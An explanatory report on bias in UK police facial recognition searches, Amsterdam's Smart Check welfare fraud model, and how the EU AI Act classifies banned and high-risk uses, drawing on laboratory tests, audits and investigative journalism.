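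Nobody compiles a watchlist for these searches, and anyone the police have arrested and photographed may be in the database, whether or not they were charged. In 2012 a judge ruled that police were unlawfully keeping photographs of people released without charge. In 2021 the government's biometrics commissioner found that forces still kept most custody images indefinitely, as Wilding (2026) recounts in *The rise of facial recognition policing*. Forces ran 3,360 searches in 2014 and nearly 20,000 in 2021. The Home Office upgraded the search software, supplied by the German company Cognitec, in 2021, and searches rose to 85,000 in 2022.

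With no watchlist, the match threshold largely determines who comes to police attention. In 2024 police chiefs raised it to reduce racial bias, then lowered it again within weeks.

### From a search to an arrest

A trained operator submits the picture, known as the probe image. The software scores it against the photographs in the database and returns a ranked list of the closest, called candidates. The police can limit the length of the list and set a threshold, a minimum score that leaves the list empty if no photograph reaches it. Without a threshold, every search returns someone, even if the person in the picture has never been arrested, because some face is always the closest.

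The operator then compares the faces and passes any candidate who seems to match to an investigating officer. The officer compares them again and is supposed to find other evidence before acting, because police treat a match as intelligence, not as proof of identity.

Officers who receive a live alert are a few metres from the person and can ask for identification on the spot. A retrospective search can point to someone at the other end of the country who doesn't know it took place, and whose first contact with the investigation may be an arrest. It can also return dozens of candidates, and even when the search succeeds, only one of them is the right person.

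### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the Cognitec software on photographs of 401 volunteers, which the Metropolitan Police had collected for Mansfield's earlier study. The testers used a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. They ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photographs they had added to the database, and 3,914 for volunteers whose photographs they had left out.

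With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The table shows the results at five thresholds. The first row gives the share of searches that found a person who was in the database. The other rows give the share of searches for someone who was not in it that returned at least one wrong candidate.

| Searches | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
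|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person in the database: found** | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |
| **Person absent: false candidate, all groups** | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Women | 41.7% | 18.7% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Men | 23.2% | 7.3% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Black | 51.0% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0% |
| White | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0% | 0% |
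| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Aged 12–20 | 33.8% | 13.5% | 3.3% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Aged 21–29 | 44.5% | 20.0% | 5.2% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Aged 30–41 | 36.9% | 15.2% | 2.2% | 0% | 0% |
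| Aged 42 and over | 15.7% | 3.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, searches for Black women returned a false candidate almost 100 times as often as searches for white women. That ratio is imprecise because the figure for white women probably comes from a single search, but chance cannot plausibly explain the difference between white volunteers and the other volunteers. At lower thresholds the ratio shrinks, to 12 at 0.75 and about 5 at 0.7, but Black women fare worse, and the gap widens from 10 percentage points to 35 and then 57.

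These rates describe the people in the probe images, but a false match harms someone in the database, usually of the same sex and ethnicity as the person sought. The harm to each group therefore also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated this effect by weighting its searches to match police arrest figures, in which about 7% of those arrested were Asian men and 69% were white men. With this weighting and a threshold of 0.7, Asian men were 27% of the top-ranked false candidates and white men were 29%. The real database has a smaller share of Asian men than the test database, so 27% is probably too high for actual searches.

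Real searches are also harder. The Police National Database is about a hundred times as large as the test database, so it contains many more lookalikes. CCTV stills are also usually worse than the volunteers' photographs. At any threshold, police should expect more false candidates and fewer true ones than the table shows.

The Home Office has refused to disclose which threshold the police use, but its summary says that at the operational setting the software found the right person, if present, in "over 99%" of searches. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The same summary says these differences arise "in a limited set of circumstances".

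### Up, and down again

The Home Office had commissioned the testing in winter 2023. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did, according to Wilding and Boffey's investigation, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The investigation is based on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces. The NPCC ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned possible matches from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed the change the following month.

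A later report by the police inspectorate gives slightly different dates. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, the NPCC told chief constables about the new setting in November 2024 and lowered it later that month. On either account, the higher threshold lasted only weeks.

The NPCC documents describe a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Raising the threshold cut the share of searches that returned possible matches from 56% to 14%, or from 560 to 140 in every 1,000. This fall doesn't measure how much less useful the tool became, because some of the 420 lost candidate lists would have included the person the police wanted and the rest would have contained only lookalikes.

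The laboratory's figures give a rough upper limit on the number of correct matches lost. The share of true matches found fell from 99.8% at a setting of 0.7 to 91.9% at 0.9, the widest range it tested. At most 140 searches can have found the right person at the higher setting. If the software had performed as well on real images as in the test, the same searches at the lower setting would have found at most 152, so the change would have lost at most 12 correct matches. The loss could be far greater with poor CCTV images. If the higher setting found only half as many of the right people as the lower one, up to 140 correct matches could have been lost.

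To compare the two settings, the police could take a sample of old probe images of people whose identities were later established by other evidence, and run each image at both settings. They would count how often the right person appeared on the list and how many wrong people appeared, and compare both numbers across ethnic groups. The sample would have to include people who turned out not to be in the database. The police would also need to know how many wrong candidates got past the two human checks and were questioned or arrested.

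Police forces together make more than 300,000 face search requests a year, but they have not kept the records needed to show how useful the searches are. The inspectorate found that forces often could not say how much the searches contributed to their investigations.

### Leads against lookalikes

The police had reasons for wanting the lower threshold. Detectives with a picture and no name may have no other lead, and a wrong candidate does little harm if an operator rejects it within a minute. The searches also help to identify missing and dead people. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, the inspectorate's statement on its report, calls the technology valuable and proportionate when police use it appropriately, and credits it with reducing the need to publish suspects' pictures in the media. The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that trained officers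 carefully review every result before anyone acts on it, and that a new algorithm was coming.

Pete Fussey, a professor who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, replied that the episode raised the question of whether the technology is useful only if its users accept bias. He added that wrong matches also waste police time.

Much depends on how many wrong candidates the human checks remove. The laboratory did not test this, and later evidence is discouraging. Inspectors found that investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it. A match does not meet the legal standard for identifying a suspect, but roughly a third of officers thought it did or were unsure. In a Home Office survey of 779 database users, nearly two-thirds could not recall any face recognition training in the past year. The checks are also difficult because the software has already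 picked out the faces most like the suspect's from millions of others.

A long list of suggested matches makes it harder still. Wilding reports that South Wales Police wrongly arrested a Black man after he appeared 32nd on the list for a stalking suspect. The force apologised and paid him damages.

The NPCC might have been right that the higher threshold lost too many good leads. But its evidence for this, as far as the published documents show, was only complaints and a count of leads, whereas the bias had been measured. It also had options besides the two settings. At 0.85 in the laboratory's test, the software still found 97.4% of the people who were there, and the false candidate rate for Black women was 1.2% instead of 9.9%. The police could also have kept the lower threshold for murders and other grave crimes, where a missed suspect matters most.

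### Who was not told

The laboratory's report became public on 4 December 2025. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had learned of the bias only the week before. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called it "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. She asked the Home Office for urgent clarity.

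Elected police and crime commissioners, who hold forces to account locally, were just as critical. In a statement from their association, APCC (2025), several complained that the failures had been known for some time but nobody had told the communities affected or leading organisations in the field. They added that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

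Something similar had happened when the search tool was new. In January 2014 Alastair MacGregor, the first biometrics commissioner, asked the police to keep him informed about their plans for it. Three months later he learned that they had already uploaded 12 million photographs and switched the search on five days earlier, according to Wilding.

Because the test results were secret in 2024, the ICO could not ask for an assessment of the reversal, and a person whom the software wrongly suggested could not use the results in a complaint. The forces that wanted more leads, meanwhile, could speak directly to the NPCC.

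### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

On 8 January 2026, five weeks after the laboratory's report came out, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton. Thames Valley Police suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. Officers from the Hampshire force handcuffed him and held him for nearly ten hours, although he offered evidence that he had been in work meetings that day. Choudhury told Wilding and Booth (*Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*) that the suspect on the CCTV footage was another man of south Asian heritage, who looked about ten years younger and had no beard. By his account, the officers who came to interview him said they could tell from comparing the pictures that he was not the suspect.

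The search used the Cognitec software on the Police National Database, according to Choudhury's solicitor in Gould (2026), *Big Brother Can't Watch What He Can't See*. His photograph was there because police had wrongly arrested him once before, in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. They released him without charge but kept the picture. He now has a second custody photograph, which he fears will lead to further arrests.

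Both human checks failed here. *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026) lists the warning signs: the distance, his lack of convictions, and a photograph more than four years old. Gould represents Choudhury in the dispute, but Thames Valley Police accept that the arrest followed a match and a visual comparison by their own officers. The force wrote to Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". It also argued that the arrest was lawful and involved no racial profiling, because officers had made their own assessment. An officer told him there was no need to raise the case for wider learning because a review of the technology was already under way.

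A higher threshold might have kept Choudhury off the list. In the laboratory's test, the rate of false candidates in searches for Asian men fell from 5.3% at a threshold of 0.8 to 0.4% at 0.85. But the police have not published his score, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 2024 reversal put him on the list. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*, he is suing for false imprisonment and for breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law. The case could reveal the score.

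### Audits and an inspection

The ICO published the last of five audits of police face recognition in August 2026. One audit covered South Wales and Gwent together, and the others covered Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester. The forces had agreed to be audited, and they accepted 93 of the 107 resulting recommendations in full and the other 14 in part. Compliance was better for live recognition than for retrospective searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. Greater Manchester Police had no policy for using the Police National Database and had not defined who was responsible for what.

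The Home Office and the NPCC told the ICO that they were relying on extra training, oversight reports and equality assessments to address the bias until they could replace the software. None of these measures changes the match threshold. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that an audit of the Metropolitan Police followed in November, and that all three of its urgent recommendations concerned retrospective searches.

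The inspectorate's report, requested by the Home Secretary a year earlier, also came out in November 2026. Inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. They found that the searchable collection still contained photographs that forces should have deleted. Their 16 recommendations included an independent oversight framework and proper records of what the searches achieve, both by the end of 2027. Big Brother Watch objected that police were still searching at biased settings in the meantime. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* reports that a coalition of 12 civil liberties groups has asked for the promised legislation to limit searches to lawfully held, up-to-date images and to require police to publish figures on wrongful identifications.

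### The replacement

The new software comes from Idemia, a French company. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test of it on the same photographs. On Idemia's scale, the highest score for two different people was 3,051 and the lowest for two pictures of the same person was 3,981, so any threshold between those scores gave no errors for any group.

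Outside that range, the software made errors. At a threshold of 2,010, searches for Black women who were not in the database produced a false candidate 9.1% of the time, compared with 3.2% for white women, though the ethnic differences at this setting were not statistically significant. At 7,727, well above the range, the software found 90.2% of the Black women in the database and 95.3% of the Black men. In a collection of 19 million, the best-scoring lookalike will probably score higher than 3,051, and a blurred image of the right person may score lower than 3,981. The gap between true and false scores may therefore close in real use, and the police would again have to choose between missed suspects and false candidates. That choice should still be much easier than with the Cognitec software, whose true and false scores overlapped even on good photographs.

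The new algorithm has been delayed. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to test it in operation early in 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that it should be in service that year. By November 2026 the plan was to make it available to forces in 2027, according to Biometric Update. The inspectorate's deadline for the whole national system is December 2027, more than three years after police chiefs learned of the bias. In Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec says that the police run version 5.5 of its product, that the current version is 5.9, and that later versions are more accurate and much less biased. Cognitec has an interest in saying so, but the laboratory could test the claim on the photographs it already has.

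The new system will begin with settings based on the laboratory's evidence. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says policing can then consider any necessary changes to the national settings "as a matter of operational policy". Unless the promised law provides otherwise, police chiefs will be able to lower the new threshold the same way they lowered the old one.

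## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: dividing wrongful investigations between groups

Amsterdam's welfare department measured the bias in its fraud model before using it on real applicants, and dropped the model in November 2023 after a poor trial. Its officials also decided openly how wrong flags should be distributed among different groups, whereas police chiefs in England and Wales had left this unstated.

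Two national systems had given the city reason to be careful. In 2019 it emerged that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts that over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and that the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The other system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), linked records from different government bodies and searched them using profiles of people already caught committing benefit fraud. According to DutchNews.nl's *UN rapporteur criticises Dutch system to identify social security fraud* (2019), the UN's rapporteur on poverty, Philip Alston, wrote to the court hearing a challenge to SyRI that the system appeared to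 discriminate against poor people and minorities. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that the District Court of The Hague found SyRI unlawful in 2020 under Article 8, the right to private life that Ed Bridges also relied on in Wales.

### What Smart Check did

Caseworkers in Amsterdam review welfare applications and send suspicious ones to the investigations department. In 2019 the city began to design a model, Smart Check, that would eventually take over this screening. The city wanted to open fewer investigations and find something wrong in a larger share of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the purpose as keeping applicants out of debt, because people who receive too much have to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

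Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns how much each value of each feature should raise or lower the score, then adds up the contributions. Staff can therefore see which facts made an application look suspicious. The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic origin. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations which features went with an "investigation-worthy" application. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

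After the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether it deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the government's public Algorithm Register. A flag therefore did not lead automatically to a refusal, but investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes unannounced, and payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of the caseworkers' investigations found no wrongdoing, according to figures that Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, gave to Pulitzer Center. Bodaar said that in those cases the city might have "wrongly harassed people".

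### Four measures, two answers

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, audited the model with the city's help. Its account, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, gives four figures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality under the original version of Smart Check. The false negative rates in the last row follow from those four.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Higher for |
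|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| False negative rate | 55.6% | 40.8% | Dutch |

Dividing a group's false positive share by its false positive rate, both given in the table, gives the proportion of its applicants whose applications were sound. That proportion is 53% for Dutch applicants (13.70 / 25.86) and 40% for the others (17.68 / 43.88), so the base rates of applicants who deserved investigation are 47% and 60%.

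Of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, 470 deserved investigation. The model flagged 346 people, 209 of them correctly, and missed the other 261 who deserved it. Of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 597 deserved investigation. The model flagged 530 people, 354 correctly, and missed the other 243.

Critics can argue that the model was unfair to either group. Among people with sound applications, non-Dutch applicants were 1.7 times as likely as Dutch applicants to face an investigation. However, flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often, which suggests that the model flagged them on weaker evidence. Both points are correct, as were the two sides' points in the dispute over COMPAS.

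The law does not prescribe a measure either. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, treats the choice as a question of values that an organisation has to justify for each algorithm. But it points out that in Dutch equality law, being selected for a check counts as a disadvantage in itself, even if no penalty follows. On that view, the gap in the share flagged (53% against 35%) also needs a justification, whether or not the flags were right.

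Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share across groups. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and that groups should bear this burden in proportion to their size. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the efficiency of the model's predictions and reflected too little of the effect on vulnerable groups.

The chosen measure has a weakness: it divides the number of wrong flags by everyone in the group, including people who deserved investigation. Suppose the city had cut wrong flags on non-Dutch applicants from 177 to 137 per 1,000, the same as for Dutch applicants. Only 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants had sound applications, compared with 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant with a sound application would therefore still have a 34% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with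 26% for a Dutch one. This matters less when few applications deserve investigation, because nearly everyone in each group then has a sound application.

### Where these percentages come from

Lighthouse Reports received results for three sets of data: the past investigations used to train and test the model, a trial run on more recent applications, and the live pilot. It does not say which set the figures above come from. Judging by the base rates, they seem to come from the past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation-worthy". Rates of 47% and 60% would be very surprising among ordinary applicants, because caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

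The table's figures more likely come from the past investigations than from the trial run, because it is hard to see how half of all ordinary applications could have deserved investigation. The ratio of the two false positive shares, 1.29, is close to what Lighthouse Reports found in the trial run, where non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but two sets of data can easily produce similar ratios. The table therefore does not mean that Smart Check would have flagged a third of all Dutch people who applied for welfare.

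The base rates describe only people whom the city had already chosen to investigate, so they don't show that non-Dutch applicants make more mistakes. If caseworkers wanted stronger grounds before referring a non-Dutch applicant's case, investigators would find errors in a larger share of those cases even if both groups made mistakes equally often. Weerts warns that false positive and false negative rates cannot be estimated reliably from such data without further assumptions. Investigating a random sample would solve this problem, but data specialists in the Dutch public sector told her that this is hard to defend to inspectors, who see little point in checking people whose applications are almost certainly in order.

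### Reweighting the training data

In the trial run, the city applied the model to applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Besides the 30% gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, the city found that people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men 14% more likely than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, whose errors instead fell more often on women and Dutch nationals.

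The team knew the project would end if it could not correct the model, and chose to reweight the training data. Ordinary training counts every past case equally, while reweighting makes some cases count more and others less so that the label is no longer correlated with the group.

Take a hypothetical training set of 500 Western and 500 non-Western applicants, in which investigators had labelled 200 of the Western and 300 of the non-Western applicants investigation-worthy. If nationality and the label were unrelated, there would be 250 in each group. The usual method divides this expected number by the actual one to get the weight:

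- Western, investigation-worthy: 250 / 200 = 1.25
- Non-Western, investigation-worthy: 250 / 300 = 0.83
- Western, not investigation-worthy: 250 / 300 = 0.83
- Non-Western, not investigation-worthy: 250 / 200 = 1.25

The developers then retrain the model on the weighted cases, in which both groups appear equally likely to deserve investigation. Smart Check never received an applicant's nationality as an input, but a feature that had predicted a need for investigation only because it was more common among non-Western applicants would now be less predictive and have less influence on the model. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in these directions. It did not try to correct differences by sex, age or parenthood.

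The method worked on the city's chosen measure. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and Pulitzer Center reports that Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved a closer look. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, took the result as permission to continue.

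Other measures got worse. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap also widened.

Side effects of this kind are common. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) tested the method on six types of classifier. Reweighting lowered the false negative rate by as much as 11.2 percentage points in groups where the predicted event was rarer, and raised it by 3.9 to 6.2 points in groups where the event was more common. In Amsterdam, the same pattern would mean that the model missed more non-Dutch applicants who deserved investigation and fewer Dutch ones. Whether being missed benefits an applicant depends on whether the city later discovers the error and demands the money back.

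When base rates differ, Chouldechova's theorem rules out only full equality between groups, so several gaps can narrow together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the trade-off when it calls it mathematically guaranteed and argues that reducing bias in the false positive rate invariably increases bias in the false discovery rate, the share flagged, or both. Suppose better information had let the original model correctly flag 260 Dutch applicants per 1,000 instead of 209, and wrongly flag 165 non-Dutch applicants instead of 177, with everything else unchanged. The gap in false positive rates would shrink from 18 points to 15, in false discovery rates from 6 to 3, and in the share flagged from 18 to 12. Reweighting adds no information about applicants, so it is much more likely than better information to move errors from one group to another.

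### The pilot of 2023

Sources give different dates for the pilot, which officials had planned to begin in March 2023. The Algorithm Register gives April to July, in a text that describes the pilot as still in progress, and separately lists September as the model's end date. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, gives April to August in an account written after the project ended. Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. April to August is probably right for the pilot as a whole. June to August may be the full-scale phase, since Pulitzer Center describes a start with a limited set of applicants and Lighthouse Reports says the model checked all incoming applications from June.

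The accounts also differ on what the caseworkers did. Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, leaving the city nothing to compare it with. The register gives an account between the two, in which staff checked every flagged application and those handling the others could still refer them for investigation. These checks gave applicants some protection from the model's mistakes, but they were not a second, independent screening of the same people.

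The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The original model had wrongly flagged men and non-Dutch applicants more often. The number of investigations rose, although the model was mainly meant to reduce it, and investigations were hardly more likely to find a problem than before.

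The city's own account, published on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favorable. According to it, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The claim about false positives is hard to reconcile with the audit, since more investigations with the same success rate must produce more wrongful ones. Lighthouse Reports' version is more convincing because it had detailed counts from the pilot.

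Those counts came from the city because data protection law prevented officials from sharing individual records. Lighthouse Reports wrote the tests, and the city ran them and returned only totals. The newsroom acknowledges that it had to trust the numbers, though it saw no sign of tampering and they largely agreed with unpublished internal reports. The city also could not reproduce its own split of the data into training and test sets, and its new results for the reweighted model did not exactly match those it had published. Even so, the audit is unusual, as *Applied and Filtered* finds few independent evaluations of how public bodies' systems behave in actual use.

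### Why the correction did not last

Investigations probably rose because the model was trained on people whom caseworkers already suspected, more than half of whom turned out to deserve investigation, and the city then applied it to everyone.

A rough calculation shows how much that can matter. In a population where half the applications deserve investigation, a score of 0.56, read as a probability, means odds of about 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of all applications deserve it, the starting odds are 7 to 93 instead of even, and the same evidence gives odds of about 0.1 to 1. An application just above the threshold would then have roughly a 9% chance of deserving investigation, not 56%. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low for the pilot and that the city could easily have raised it.

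A higher threshold would have reduced the number of wrong flags without necessarily changing who received them. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports does not settle on a cause. One possibility is that the difference between nationalities was smaller among the 2023 applicants than in the old data, so the weights overcorrected for it. That would not directly explain the result for women, because the weights did not account for sex, but that result could still have been a side effect, as the change for parents was.

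Chance could also explain the gap. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and 7% of all applicants were wrongly flagged, a 22% gap would amount to about 62 women and 50 men. Even if the model treated the sexes identically, a gap at least that large would arise by chance roughly a quarter of the time. Chance would be a less plausible explanation if the same percentage gap appeared among more wrong flags. This may be why the city called its analysis inconclusive while Lighthouse Reports reported a new bias from much the same numbers.

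### Objections to using any such model

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, opposed the experiment for reasons that a better threshold and a longer trial would not have addressed. It heard about the plan in the autumn of 2021 and, after two more meetings, wrote in March 2022 that the city should end the experiment. It objected to variables such as year of birth, which it considered discriminatory, and to the use of algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also thought that processing so much personal information was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That is roughly consistent with the city's own figures, in which caseworkers flagged about 7% of people and found nothing in more than half of the cases they investigated.

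The developers dropped age and several other variables and continued with the project. The city's data protection officer, Amsterdam's Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved it. De Koning doubted that the whole Participation Council would ever have supported it. He thought there was "too much emotion" about the benefit system, and that the council's members feared another scandal. This explains their opposition but does not address the point about proportionality, which would apply even to an unbiased model.

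Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned in 2023 that reweighting by nationality could make the averages equal while the model still discriminated against, say, women with a migration background. If the city corrected that, the model might still be unfair to migrant women in particular postcodes, and bias would be harder to detect in smaller groups. The audit could not test this because it covered sex, age, nationality and parenthood one at a time.

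De Zwart also questioned whether a government may judge people by patterns in other people's past behaviour at all. He suggested that the city build an algorithm to find residents who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Weerts uses a similar system as an example, in which false negatives matter most because anyone the system misses goes without help.

The city responded to such criticism in the public register, saying that the reweighted model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations. This was a fair argument as a comparison with the caseworkers, and the pilot was a reasonable way to test it. The elected city council had little say in whether to run the pilot. Officials told its members only in March 2023, the month it was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt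 that the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

### The decision to stop

In early November 2023 de Zwart formally advised the city to give up the model. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the council he was stopping the pilot. De Koning and others on the team had wanted about 12 more months of testing. Council members examined the evaluation in early 2024 and backed the alderman's decision that April.

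The city had said beforehand that it would judge the model on whether it was free of bias and whether it found errors better than caseworkers did. According to openresearch.amsterdam, Groot Wassink stopped because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination, so an inconclusive test counted as a failure. Britain's police chiefs had applied the opposite rule when they lowered their face-matching threshold despite a measured bias. No pilot of 1,600 applications could prove that a model does not discriminate, so Amsterdam's standard may lead a city to reject models that are fairer than its own staff.

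The city's openness made it harder to continue the project quietly. It had registered the model publicly, and when Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in January 2023, the city released them at once. Journalists published their findings only in June 2025, after the decision to end the project, so they did not force it. But Groot Wassink told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also describes political pressure before officials ended the project.

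The city could also return to its old method without a gap in service, because the model had handled the first screening for only a few months and the caseworkers were still there. The project's cost was modest, at an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Dropping the model would have cost much more if the city had dismissed its screening staff or signed a long contract with a supplier.

But the city had found that the old method was biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the outcome "a bit like no decision", because many of de Zwart's objections also apply to caseworkers. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. When reporters asked Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council about the caseworkers' bias, she replied that the council had always said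 the process was discriminatory. The council ceased to exist in 2024. The city has promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

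## The EU AI Act: amending a legal list of banned and high-risk uses

Amsterdam's officials had to decide for themselves whether a city may score welfare applicants. The EU's AI Act, which has applied in stages since February 2025, settles such questions in advance for the member states. It has one list of banned practices and another of high-risk uses, which are legal but come with duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act for the first time in July 2026, adding two bans and postponing the duties for high-risk uses.

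### What is on the two lists

The bans are in Article 5. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording. One ban prohibits supplying or using a system that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if it distorts their behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. So a company may still aim a system at pensioners or people in debt, provided it does not manipulate them into harming themselves or others.

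Most of the other bans depend on purpose. They cover social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools (except for medical or safety reasons), and face databases built by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or CCTV. Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime "based solely" on profiling or personality traits, but the ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment of facts linked to a crime.

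Annex III lists the high-risk uses, grouped into eight areas.

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; inferring protected characteristics; recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components for traffic, water, gas and electricity |
| Education | Admissions, marking, detecting cheating |
| Employment | Recruitment, promotion, dismissal, monitoring of staff |
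| Essential services | Eligibility for public benefits, credit scoring, priority of emergency calls |
| Policing | Assessing evidence, or the risk that someone will offend or become a victim |
| Migration and borders | Assessing risks posed by travellers; examining asylum and visa applications |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges apply the law; influencing elections |

A welfare office still needs a legal basis to score applicants, because a place on this list does not authorise a use. The Act also requires the supplier, which it calls the provider, to manage risks, check its data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The supplier certifies its own compliance for most of these uses, and only biometric systems can need an outside assessor. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs.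 Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most of these systems.

Neither the banned list nor the high-risk list sets a maximum error rate. Article 9 requires the supplier to define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing, test against them, and reduce the remaining risk until it is acceptable. The Act largely leaves suppliers and deployers to decide how many false positives are acceptable, though technical standards may eventually narrow their choice.

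### Exemptions from the lists

A supplier can also conclude that a system in one of these areas is not high-risk. Article 6(3) allows this if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. The system must also meet one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
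- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically evaluates personal data to judge things such as someone's finances, reliability or behaviour. Smart Check, for example, would have counted as high-risk because it scored individual applicants, even though it only prepared cases for human investigators.

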